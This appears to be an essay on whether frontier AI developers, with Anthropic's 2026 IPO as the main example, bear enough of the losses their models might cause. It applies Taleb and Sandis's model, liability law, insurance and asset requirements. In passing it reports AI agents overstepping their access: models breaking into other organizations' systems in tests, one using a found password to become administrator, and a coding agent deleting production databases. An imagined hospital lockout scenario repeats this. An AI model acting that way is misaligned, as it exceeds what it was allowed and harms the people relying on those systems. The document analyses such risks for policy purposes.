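# Skin in the Game and AI Developers' Exposure to Catastrophic Losses

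## How an AI company divides gains and losses

Decision-makers have skin in the game when they are exposed to the harm their decisions may do to others. Pilots have it because they are on the plane, while the officials who approve the plane mostly don't. The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb argues that people who keep the gains from a risk and pass its rare, severe losses to others will take too much of it. This argument is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI and Google.

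On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its shares on a stock market. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and by the end of the first day's trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic itself sold roughly 956 million of the shares (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026), so nearly all of the money went to the company rather than to earlier investors. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

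A share is a claim on part of a company's profits, and on whatever remains if the company closes and pays its debts. It usually carries a vote as well. Anthropic has separated votes from claims on profits. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which its seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters and no claim on profits. A trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Members of the public who bought shares in November got a claim on profits but very little say in how much risk the company takes to earn them.

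### An imagined accident

Suppose a network of twelve hospitals buys an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A software firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The hospitals tell it to find and repair security holes before an audit. The agent comes across an old administrator password, uses it, and changes the settings of the server that controls log-ins. For eleven days no doctor or nurse can open patient records, pharmacy orders or laboratory results. Ambulances go to other hospitals and surgeons postpone operations. Three patients die who would probably have survived with faster treatment.

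Each part of this story happened separately in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which the model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator and then changed system settings. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens its discussion of insurance with a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company named PocketOS in April. Outages not attributed to AI have already affected patients in similar ways. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) reports that the hospital also put off elective care after the incident in November.

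This example assumes $400 million in total harm. The hospitals' lost income and repairs account for $250 million, patients' deaths and injuries for $100 million, and losses to neighboring hospitals, public ambulance services and the state for $50 million. These figures are invented, as is the division below, which assumes that the victims' lawyers are very successful.

| Who | Final share of the $400 million |
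| --- | --- |
| Developer and its insurer | $200 million |
| Software firm that built the agent | $5 million |
| Hospitals and their insurer | $145 million |
| Neighboring hospitals, ambulance services, the state | $50 million |
| Patients and families | Nothing in money, if every claim succeeds |
| Developer's shareholders | No bill of their own; about one cent per $83 share, through the developer's loss |
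| Developer's executives | No bill of their own; the same cent on each share they hold |

The patients and their families bear their own losses unless they can shift them onto somebody else, mainly through tort law, which lets people who have been harmed sue those responsible for money. Deciding whom to sue is difficult because the model's maker, the cloud company that hosts it, the firm that customized the agent and the user who gave it the task may all share the responsibility, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs would have to prove only that the defendant caused the harm, while under negligence they must also prove that it took too little care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they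 regard AI as socially useful. The plaintiffs would then have to find a fault in how the developer tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. This is hard, but it may not require examining the software. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares it with a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself.

Some of the harm never reaches a court. A patient whose tumor grew during a six-week delay may be unable to prove what the delay did. The ambulance service in the next county, which paid its crews overtime, probably has no claim against anyone. Economists call such costs externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision and its contracts. A company's prospectus tells investors what it is selling and what could go wrong. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*,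 the business scholar Chakravorti (2026) complained that Anthropic's prospectus treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti wants a second document to count the costs to everyone else.

Suppose the hospitals' contract caps the software firm's liability at one year's fees, $5 million. The hospitals turn to their insurer for whatever the firm and the developer don't pay. Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber insurance claim, but the hospitals' policy may not cover it here. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most such policies are written on the assumption of a security breach, while an agent can do damage with access that the customer deliberately gave it. In August, most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for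 AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears their losses. A hospital certain of a full payout has less reason to pay someone to watch the agent, and a developer has less reason to test the agent if its customers absorb the damage.

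The developer bears the remaining $200 million, which is not much for a company of Anthropic's size. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that it had about $131 billion on hand before the offering. Its insurer might pay part of the loss, but Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also found uncapped indemnities in the filing, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit. Contracts with such promises would leave the developer with more of the loss than the imagined contract does.

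The payment affects shareholders only through the value of their shares. Limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested, and their losses here are far below that limit. They could easily lose more from alarmed customers leaving than from the damages. Executives are in much the same position, and one with $1 billion of shares loses about $133,000. If the families sue the executives personally, directors' and officers' insurance (D&O insurance) exists to pay such claims. The state pays for investigators, emergency care and the long-term support of injured patients, and it will probably recover little of this.

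### Ordinary harm, catastrophe and extinction

The hospital accident is terrible for its victims, but it counts as ordinary harm here because the developer has enough money to compensate them. Whether the law will make it do so is uncertain.

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of billions of dollars or many deaths, after which courts still function and most people are still alive. It is fairly easy to picture AI causing one, because thousands of organizations can run the same model with the same flaw. Insurers are worried about this, and Claims Journal reported that some are discussing exclusions for events in which a single model contributes to losses at many organizations at once. If the imagined accident were a thousand times larger, it would cost $400 billion. Anthropic's $131 billion and the roughly $79 billion that it raised for itself in November come to $210 billion, and it has other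 plans for that money. Ortutay reports that it has committed to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years. A company that owns too little to pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and at this scale even one of the most valuable companies in the world may be. Its insurers would not cover the difference. Anthropic told investors that one insurer, or the industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The victims and the state would bear the remaining losses.

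Such an event is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, the $400 billion loss costs society an average of $400 million a year, the same as one hospital accident every year. The hospital accidents would be in the news each year, but about 99 decades in 100 would pass without a catastrophe, so a developer that ignored the risk would look prudent for a long time.

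Human extinction differs from other losses because nobody would be left to sue, pay or be punished. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "existential risks to humanity" among its warnings. A developer's staff would die with everyone else, so they are exposed to this loss even without legal liability.

The remedies work differently at these three scales. Strict liability helps most with ordinary harm, where the developer has the money to pay and the obstacle is proof. Compulsory insurance is meant for catastrophe. The developer must buy cover in advance, so that victims can draw on more than its own assets, up to the amount that insurers will sell. Personal accountability would compensate hardly anyone, but a ban or a prison sentence still punishes executives when the company is bankrupt. None of the three is any use after an extinction, so they can only help prevent one, for instance through a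 heavy penalty for a near miss (an accident with limited harm that could have been a catastrophe or worse) or through an insurer that refuses cover until the developer fixes a problem.

### The argument in four premises

The case for giving AI developers more skin in the game runs as follows.

1. Those who decide keep a large part of the gains.
2. They bear a small part of the worst losses.
3. People so placed take risks that those exposed would refuse.
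4. Making them bear more of the loss would make them more careful.

Anthropic is an awkward case for the first premise, even though it is worth over a trillion dollars. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that its founders say they plan to donate 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. That would leave the seven of them $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The trustees who elect most of the board have no financial stake, although Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule them. The pledge weakens the premise less than its size suggests, since people who plan to give a fortune away can still want it to be large. A more general objection is that if customers and the public get most of the value of AI, developers keep only a small part of the total gain and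 could as easily be too timid as too bold.

Whether the second premise holds depends on whether a founder's loss is measured against the founder's wealth or against the total harm. In the $400 billion catastrophe, a founder who loses $4 billion has lost an entire fortune and borne 1% of the harm. Anyone who thinks personal ruin frightens people about as much as bearing the full loss would can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it matters. The premise requires the opposite, that decision-makers who imagine losing everything they have stop counting any further damage. Extinction tests the premise differently, because the decision-makers would die along with everyone else.

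The comparison in the third premise is with what the exposed people would choose if they knew the odds, and they would not refuse every risk. Patients might well accept an agent that sometimes fails if it saves more people than it kills. Developers giving up real money for caution would be evidence against the premise. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release when more testing is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. A record of expensive delays would be stronger evidence than this statement of policy. Anthropic also conceded, as Mills noted, that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

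The fourth premise could be false even if the other three are true, in which case the problem would be real but the proposed remedy wouldn't work. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. This expert judgment from a neighboring field gives the premise some support. Accident records from industries where heavier liability made no difference would count against it. So would signs that developers don't believe in the danger, because people don't guard against a loss they think is impossible, however much of it they would bear. A developer convinced that a less careful rival will otherwise build the technology first may also continue despite almost any personal exposure. Heavier penalties also give companies another reason to hide near misses, which are the incidents outsiders most need to hear about.

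## Taleb's rule and the mathematics of hidden losses

Taleb worked out the rule with the philosopher Constantine Sandis in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2014), before writing the popular book *Skin in the Game* (2018). They propose that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to face some damage as well, whatever the context. They call this "certainly necessary" as a protection against rare, severe losses but "perhaps not sufficient". A system that stayed safe for a long time under people with nothing to lose would therefore refute their claim, but a company that took a terrible risk despite having a great deal to lose would not.

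Taleb and Sandis take their model from Hammurabi's code, a Babylonian law from about 3,800 years ago that prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. They call this the best risk-management rule ever. A builder can save money on the foundations, where an inspector is unlikely to notice. In a talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) added that the builder may not know much about the risks but knows more than the inspector. This makes the comparison with AI more plausible, because developers can't fully explain how their models work but do know which tests they skipped.

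The penalty can be a payment instead of a matching injury, as long as it is large enough to discourage the harm. Taleb and Sandis cite the Talmud's discussion of "an eye for an eye", which treats the phrase as figurative because the literal rule would let a blind attacker go unpunished. In everyday cases they want people to use what they make, so cooks should taste their own food and helicopter mechanics should be ready to fly in the machines they repair. Taleb told the Stanford audience a story that a reader had sent from Brazil, where helicopter crashes became rarer after engineers had to take a half-hour ride once a month. The story includes no figures, and it concerns an easy case because a mechanic usually knows what a careful repair looks like. A developer that runs its own model on its own computers is exposed to everyday bugs as the mechanic is to bad repairs, but it is much less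 exposed when the model locks the doctors at twelve hospitals out of their records.

Taleb and Sandis call the rule a heuristic and contrast it with regulation. Two people can adopt it without the state, for instance when a customer agrees to buy only what the seller also uses. But Hammurabi's code was a law, and someone had to enforce it. The voluntary version also protects only people who can make a contract. In the imagined accident, the hospitals could have demanded that the developer share their losses, but their patients and the ambulance service in the next county could not. Protecting them requires laws such as strict liability, compulsory insurance and personal penalties for executives, which are regulations even if the heuristic inspired them.

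Taleb and Sandis also count reputation as skin in the game, because a surgeon whose mistakes are visible loses future patients. They expect reputation to fail as a deterrent when the gains are large enough to make up for a bad name, or when the harm is hard to trace and people can shift the blame. After the hospital accident, the developer, the software firm and the hospitals' own technicians could blame one another for years.

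Evidence from pollution suggests that a company's concern for its reputation protects outsiders poorly. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated an earlier study of how share prices react to news of a violation. Prices fell, but on average the companies suffered no significant reputational loss beyond the direct costs of the violation. Newer data gave the same result. Legal penalties had risen since the earlier study but had shrunk relative to the companies' market value. Reputational losses may be small because most victims of pollution are not the polluter's customers. If so, an AI developer's concern for its reputation should protect the hospitals that buy its model better than it protects outsiders.

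### What the agent can expect to earn

In economics, an agent is someone who decides, and a principal is someone for whom, or at whose risk, the agent decides. (AI agents are a separate matter.) A fund manager is an agent, and the investors in the fund are the principals. Taleb and Sandis give their agent a share of every gain, no part of any loss, and a job that lasts until the first loss. What the agent can expect to earn depends on these quantities:

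- γ (gamma), the agent's share of the gains
- F⁺, the probability that a period ends in a gain
- E⁺, the average gain in the periods that do

The agent collects in the first period with probability F⁺. To collect in the second, the agent needs two good periods in a row, which happens with probability F⁺ × F⁺, and so on. Adding F⁺ + (F⁺)² + (F⁺)³ + … without end gives F⁺/(1 − F⁺), the average number of gains before the first loss. Each gain brings the agent γ × E⁺ on average, so:

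expected payoff = γ × E⁺ × F⁺/(1 − F⁺)

The chance of a loss, 1 − F⁺, is in the formula. The size of the loss is not.

Suppose the agent takes 10% of the gains and can choose between two projects.

| | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good period | +3, probability 0.9 | +3, probability 0.99 |
| Bad period | −7, probability 0.1 | −1,000, probability 0.01 |
| Average result per period | +2 | −7.03 |
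| Average number of gains before the first loss | 9 | 99 |
| Agent's expected payoff | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| Everyone else's expected total, including the first loss | +17.3 | −732.7 |

An agent who cares only about pay will choose B, which pays eleven times as much and is a disaster for everyone else. If the possible loss were a million instead of a thousand, the agent's expected pay would still be 29.7.

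Most of B's appeal comes from the threat of dismissal. An agent who could keep the job after a loss would expect nearly the same from each project, 0.27 per period from A and 0.297 from B. Dismissal is the same penalty for any loss, so agents benefit from making losses rare but have no reason to keep them small. A fixed fine has the same flaw and can make the problem worse. With a fine of 10 for any loss, the agent would lose 7.3 on average from A and still gain 19.7 from B, and so would refuse the good project and accept the terrible one. The penalty has to grow with the harm to make A the better choice for the agent. Taleb and Sandis require only "some damage", which isn't enough in their own model.

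The formula assumes that the agent could go on indefinitely. Over 20 periods, the expected payoffs are 2.4 from A and 5.4 from B, so the temptation is smaller but still there. B also looks much safer from outside, because it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 periods without a loss, compared with 12% for A.

Taleb and Sandis cite the pay of American corporate managers as a real case. By their figures, stock market investors lost up to $2 trillion between 2000 and 2010, compared with holding cash or Treasury bills, while managers received more than $400 billion. This suggests that managers keep their pay when shareholders lose, but it is weak evidence that they had been hiding risks, because share prices were unusually high in 2000 and might have fallen anyway.

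### Growing stakes

A person with a good record usually gets more to manage. Taleb and Sandis point to IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing in the absence of losses until it failed in the subprime crisis. To model this, they let the stake grow by a constant rate r each period for as long as no loss occurs. A multiplier then takes the place of F⁺/(1 − F⁺) in the formula. These are the multipliers for a project with a 0.9 chance of a good period:

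| Growth in the stake per period | Multiplier in the paper | Corrected multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (r = 0) | 5.47 | 7.9 |
| About 11% (r = 0.1) | 19.59 | 18.9 |
| About 22% (r = 0.2) | 86.53 | 62 |
| About 35% (r = 0.3) | 445.59 | 272 |

The paper's figures match a horizon of 20 periods but need correcting. They omit the runs in which no loss ever happens, which are the best ones for the agent. With growth, they also apply the stake at the end of a run to all of its earlier periods, when it was smaller. The corrections change the numbers considerably, but the argument holds because rapid growth still multiplies the agent's expected payoff by more than 30.

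Growth also makes it more valuable to postpone the first loss. When the stake is constant, raising the chance of a good period from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the agent's payoff by about five. When the stake grows by 35% per period, the same change multiplies the payoff by 65. By the twentieth period the stake is about 400 times its original size, and a loss in that period would be larger by the same factor.

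Taleb and Sandis are only partly fair when they complain that economists had treated such losses as an afterthought. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues had already modeled an agent who can make large, infrequent losses less likely through effort that nobody else can observe. In the best contract, the agent is paid only after enough time without a loss, and a loss stops the payments. The project grows only when the agent has enough future pay at stake, and it shrinks after repeated losses. IndyMac also grew on a good record, but under this contract the agent's own possible loss would have grown with the firm.

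Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, studied fund managers who take hidden tail risks to look skilled for a while. Their remedy is also to change when the manager is paid, depending on cumulative performance. Both models support Taleb and Sandis's diagnosis and offer a more precise remedy. The complaint keeps some force because the principal in Biais and colleagues' model knows how likely losses are with and without effort, while Taleb and Sandis worry most about cases in which nobody knows those probabilities.

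### Removing reckless people

Exposure can deter people from causing harm, because they take more care when they expect to pay for it. Taleb and Sandis think economists overlooked a different effect, filtering, which removes people who take bad risks. Bad drivers, for example, eventually crash and stop endangering others, even if they never become more careful. Arnold Kling's review of the 2018 book for Econlib quotes Taleb's view that people don't learn much from mistakes and "it is the system that learns", by eliminating those who keep making them. Filtering matters when people can't see the danger they create. Liability won't deter a developer that is sure its model is safe, but bankruptcy would still put it out of business.

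Filtering works badly for rare losses. Suppose a thousand agents run project A, another thousand run project B, and any loss ends a career. After 20 periods, about 120 of the agents running A and about 820 of those running B are left, so the filter has mostly removed the wrong people. It would work better if each agent had to pay 10% of the loss and left only when unable to pay. Most agents running A could pay 0.7 out of their earnings and continue, while a bill for 100 would force out almost anyone running B. But half of the agents running B would still be in business after 68 periods, which is longer than most careers if a period is a year.

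Executives can also leave before the loss arrives. *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2013) models managers who move from firm to firm so that nobody discovers how good they are, while long-term risks accumulate. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent* (2014), traces excessive risk-taking to this freedom to move before a risk materializes. An AI executive who cut back a safety program and left two years before the accident would pass through the filter with an excellent record. Filtering is also useless against a loss that ruins everyone at once. For catastrophic AI risks, then, the case for skin in the game depends almost entirely on deterrence.

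### An AI developer as the agent

The closest an AI company comes to choosing project B is spending less on guarding against a disaster that has never happened. The savings show up in its accounts every quarter, while the added risk stays hidden until the disaster happens.

In the model, the agent's position depends on past results, and the first loss ends it. Neither condition fits AI developers well. Investors in Anthropic's public offering were mostly paying for profits it hasn't made yet, and they bought shares even though it had disclosed break-ins by its models during security tests. A company that can survive ordinary accidents has less reason to exchange them for rare disasters, because most of B's advantage came from the threat of dismissal. This weakens the prediction that developers will seek out hidden tail risks, but it doesn't give them a reason to care how large a disaster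 would be.

The founders' pledge to donate most of their equity doesn't change the choice between the projects either. It reduces γ by four-fifths for both, so B still pays eleven times as much as A.

The model also assumes that periods are independent and that the odds never change. But AI systems become more capable with each generation, and a safe record with weak systems may be little evidence of how safe strong ones will be. Suppose the first generation carries a 0.1% chance of disaster and the chance doubles with each generation. There is a 97% chance of getting through the first five generations safely, but the tenth carries a 51% risk. These numbers are invented, and a developer that learned from its minor accidents might lower the odds instead. But if the risk does rise, investors and regulators who rely on the record will be overconfident when the risk is highest.

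A tail of rare, large losses can stay hidden without anyone lying. Taleb and Sandis take the 80/20 pattern, in which a few large events account for most of the total, and apply it to losses. More than 90% of results are then better than the true average, so someone could watch honestly for years and come away with much too optimistic a view.

AI developers are unusual in publishing their worst fears, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, so they are not hiding these dangers the way a builder might hide a weak foundation. But a list of dangers doesn't show how likely they are, and the developer may not know either. Taleb and Sandis argue that small errors in a risk model can change an estimated probability from one in a million to one in 50. The list also doesn't show whether the developer cut a month of testing to release its AI model before a competitor's.

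The agent's payoff in the formula is the same whether or not other people know about the loss. Concealment explains why the principals accept the arrangement. Investors in a fund that discloses project B will take their money out, since the loss would be theirs. Shareholders in an AI developer might read every warning and buy the shares anyway, because their liability is limited and most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on people who never had a choice. Disclosure therefore answers the charge that developers deceive their investors, but not the complaint that they impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Disclosure may help indirectly if it leads voters to demand better laws.

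The Economist's *Nassim Taleb explains the power of “skin in the game”* (2018) quotes Taleb's advice to ignore what people say and watch "how much of their necks they are putting on the line". By this standard, an expensive delay by an AI developer counts for more than a published warning.

### Symmetry and moral luck

Taleb and Sandis also defend the rule as fair. They see the same symmetry in "an eye for an eye", the Golden Rule, the Silver Rule (don't do to others what you wouldn't want them to do to you) and Kant's principle of acting only on maxims one could will as universal laws. They admit that none of these works exactly as worded. The Golden Rule, for example, would let someone kiss a stranger because they would like a stranger to kiss them.

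Taleb's symmetry rule is meant as a constraint on all moral theories rather than as another complete theory. It is a reason to be suspicious of anyone, whatever their moral or political views, who justifies keeping the benefits of a risk while passing the losses to others. AI developers often defend their work by its expected benefits to humanity. Even if those benefits are real, the rule requires developers to explain why other people should bear the losses.

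The rule also gives Taleb and Sandis a position on moral luck, the problem of whether people deserve more blame when things beyond their control turn out badly. In the standard example, two drivers are equally reckless, but only one kills a pedestrian. By their account, the philosopher Bernard Williams thought the unlucky driver guilty of something worse, while Kantians hold both drivers liable only for reckless driving. Taleb and Sandis reject both views and argue that a certain kind of reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter even if nobody dies. A developer that released a dangerous model without causing harm would then deserve as much blame as one whose model killed people, which is a moral reason to penalize near misses.

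The belief that two speeding drivers are equally guilty, even if only one causes an accident, fits awkwardly with Hammurabi's law, which punished only the builder whose house fell down. Taleb and Sandis could reasonably reply that all careless builders lived under the same threat, and that their rule requires exposure to a penalty rather than the penalty itself. Still, anyone who holds that belief has grounds for fining both drivers for speeding. Such a fine regulates conduct and doesn't depend on an accident.

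Taleb and Sandis are just as strict about repeated risks. If one action in a thousand ends in tragedy, a person may not perform thousands of them and defend each one as a small risk. A thousand such actions carry a 63% chance of at least one tragedy. Poole (2018), in *Why author Nassim Nicholas Taleb is the ideal public thinker*, has a low opinion of much of the 2018 book but calls its discussion of this point brilliant. A developer that releases a series of models, each with an acceptable risk by itself, is open to the same objection about repeated risks. Taleb and Sandis add that the acceptable probability falls as the possible damage rises, but they give no formula for how fast.

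They also reject bad luck as an excuse when someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A developer that has published warnings of a catastrophe can't easily claim afterward that nobody foresaw it.

### How much exposure is enough

Some of the harshest criticism of the book does not dispute its main idea. Poole objects that many of Taleb's maverick ideas are old. William James, for example, had long before suggested that people judge religious beliefs by their usefulness. Law & Liberty's *Skin in the Review* accuses Taleb of misreading Kant, Pascal and Robert Nozick. It estimates that only about a third of the book concerns its supposed subject, but finds that third interesting and true.

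The Economist raised the more serious objection that inaction can also do harm. Taleb condemns Western politicians for intervening in Libya, but the people of Benghazi might have been slaughtered if NATO had stayed away, and failing to intervene in Rwanda also had consequences. People who argue against acting usually have no skin in the game either. An AI developer that holds back a useful medical model for a year doesn't suffer what happens to the patients it would have saved. Making developers bear losses only for the harm they cause, and not for the harm they fail to prevent, could make them too cautious.

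In *Dead Weight*, a review in Skeptic, Chris Edwards asks what "some price" means. He wonders whether a high school football coach who risks young players' brains should have to suffer concussions, or whether losing the game is enough, and complains that Taleb never explains what symmetry would look like. Taleb and Sandis had partly answered this by saying that the penalty can be money, as long as it is high enough to discourage the harm, but they don't say how to calculate the amount.

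Suppose the agent choosing between projects A and B still takes 10% of the gains but now has to pay a fixed percentage of the first loss. At 1%, the agent expects 2.6 from A and 19.7 from B and still chooses B. Above about 3%, the agent expects to lose money on B. Above about 39%, the agent expects to lose money on A too, and turns down a project that would have left everyone else better off. Any share between those limits leads the agent to choose A, which is the right choice, so the agent can bear much less than the full harm. This supports Taleb's rule and partly answers The Economist, because a wide range of shares prevents the reckless choice without blocking the worthwhile project.

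But the limits depend on the odds, which a court or legislature setting a penalty for AI developers would have to guess. The agent also needs to be able to pay. Three percent of project B's loss is 30, slightly more than the agent can expect to earn from the project in total. If the loss comes in the tenth period, the agent will have earned only 2.7 by then.

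## Limited liability and harms too large to pay for

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it has caused, but the company can't pay more than it has. Limited liability then stops victims from collecting the rest from its shareholders.

Anthropic could hardly have raised $79 billion from strangers without limited liability. If an AI disaster cost $2 trillion and a court held Anthropic liable for all of it, the $210 billion that the company had after its public offering would go to the victims. If the shareholders then owed the rest in proportion to their holdings, someone who had bought 100 shares for $8,300 would get a bill for about $9,900. Few people would buy shares on those terms without watching the company closely. Investors usually reduce risk by spreading their savings over hundreds of companies, but that would mean accepting hundreds of possible bills. Akey and Appel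 (2021) write in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that economists credit limited liability with solving both problems.

The people whose claims go unpaid bear the cost. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or demand collateral, but the patients in the imagined hospital accident had no chance to negotiate similar protections.

Limited liability also protects companies that own other companies. A technology company could put a dangerous project into a subsidiary and, if the subsidiary went bankrupt, usually lose only what it had invested there. Akey and Appel point out that the standard defense of limited liability is weaker here, because many of its benefits to small shareholders, such as not having to monitor the business, don't extend to a parent company. Courts are therefore more willing to make a parent company pay than an individual shareholder.

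### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how a shortage of assets changes behavior before an accident happens. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to a $100,000 judgment the same as one that leads to a $30,000 judgment, since either takes everything they own.

Suppose a company has assets W, and there is a probability p that it will cause harm L, for which it is fully liable. Society can expect to lose p × L. The company can expect to lose

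p × min(L, W)

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two amounts are the same until the harm exceeds the assets. After that, the company's expected loss stops growing.

If a developer has $150 billion and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, society's expected loss is $20 billion, but the developer's is only $1.5 billion. A $5 billion precaution that halved the chance of the disaster would reduce society's expected loss by $10 billion and the developer's by only $0.75 billion, so a developer that cares only about its own money would skip it.

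How rich would the developer have to be to take the precaution? The answer depends on the liability rule.

| Developer's assets | What the precaution saves it under strict liability | What the precaution saves it under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

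The incentive is stronger under negligence because a developer that takes proper care avoids liability altogether, while under strict liability taking care only makes liability less likely. A developer breaks even on the precaution if it has $500 billion under negligence, or $1 trillion under strict liability. Shavell proved the general version of this result, which assumes that a court would know about the precaution and consider skipping it careless.

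The problem is worse for precautions that limit the damage instead of preventing the accident. Suppose that for the same $5 billion the developer could build a containment system that reduced the harm from $2 trillion to $200 billion. This would save society $18 billion on average, but a developer with $150 billion would save nothing, because the smaller disaster would bankrupt it too. Taleb and Sandis's agent was also indifferent to the size of the loss, but that agent had no share in losses, whereas this developer is liable for all of them.

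Shavell distinguishes how carefully a company does something from whether it should do it at all. A developer deciding whether to release the model will compare its expected profit with an expected bill of $1.5 billion, even though the expected harm is $20 billion. It would therefore gain from releasing a model that brings in $3 billion and benefits nobody else, although the harm to others would be far larger than that gain. Many models do benefit their users, and some would benefit them enough to justify $20 billion of expected harm.

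A shortage of assets can also make precautions slightly cheaper for a company, because if it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) takes this point from the economist Randolph Beard and adds that the effect is smaller for rarer accidents. In the example, the effect is worth $25 million, or half a percent of the precaution's cost.

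Fear of ruin could matter much more. The developer would have to regard ruin as a loss of $1 trillion, nearly seven times what it owns, to justify spending $5 billion on reducing the chance of ruin by half a percentage point. Some companies might value their survival that highly, particularly if they expect their best years to be ahead of them.

A company might also care about the people it could harm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Directors who took this duty seriously would buy the precaution even if the formula didn't justify the expense. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the people at risk depend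 on the directors to honor it.

The obvious remedy is to require companies in dangerous businesses to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, doesn't require a new corporation to have any minimum amount of capital. In the example, the minimum under strict liability would have to be $1 trillion, which would close down most of the industry. It would also exclude a developer that is willing to pay the $20 billion of expected harm but doesn't have $1 trillion. Shavell (2005) raises this objection to asset requirements in general in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Compulsory insurance is the usual alternative.

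### Companies whose exposure changed

When an oil well runs dry, someone has to plug it, or it can pollute the groundwater. A small driller can pump the oil, pay out the profits and go bankrupt before the plugging is due, leaving the state to deal with an orphaned well. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy bonds, a form of private insurance against damage that a driller's own assets wouldn't cover. Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

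Drillers had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, starting in March 2002. The regulator had assigned each company its renewal month, so companies couldn't choose to comply late. In the first year, 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. The number of wells orphaned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. Boomhower also found that small drillers produced about 5% less once they had bonds, while license renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output.

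*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. Shavell's formula predicts this difference, because large companies could already pay the liabilities from their wells. The difference is also hard to explain by anything that affected the whole industry, such as the price of oil.

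Some of the improvement came from what Taleb and Sandis call filtering. The drillers with the worst environmental records left, and larger companies with better records took over most of the production. Filtering worked among thousands of companies, but it would be much harder with a handful of frontier developers.

The formula depends on the ratio of assets to harm, so the Texas drillers can be compared with companies worth over a trillion dollars, even though four-fifths of the drillers had revenue of less than about $1 million a year. A developer with $150 billion that could cause $2 trillion of harm is in the same position as a driller with $75,000 whose well could cause $1 million of damage. For the hospital accident, where the harm is $400 million, the same developer is like one of the large drillers.

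Companies can also pass a risk to someone with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas companies often sell wells that bring in little revenue, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce similar amounts after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

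Ringleb and Wiggins had described a similar pattern in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared American industries between 1967 and 1980 and argued that large companies were moving hazardous work into small corporations that could go bankrupt if workers or neighbors later fell ill. They estimated that attempts to escape liability increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%. This evidence is weaker than the Texas study because hazardous industries may have attracted small companies for other reasons, and there was no single change in the law that would allow a before-and-after comparison.

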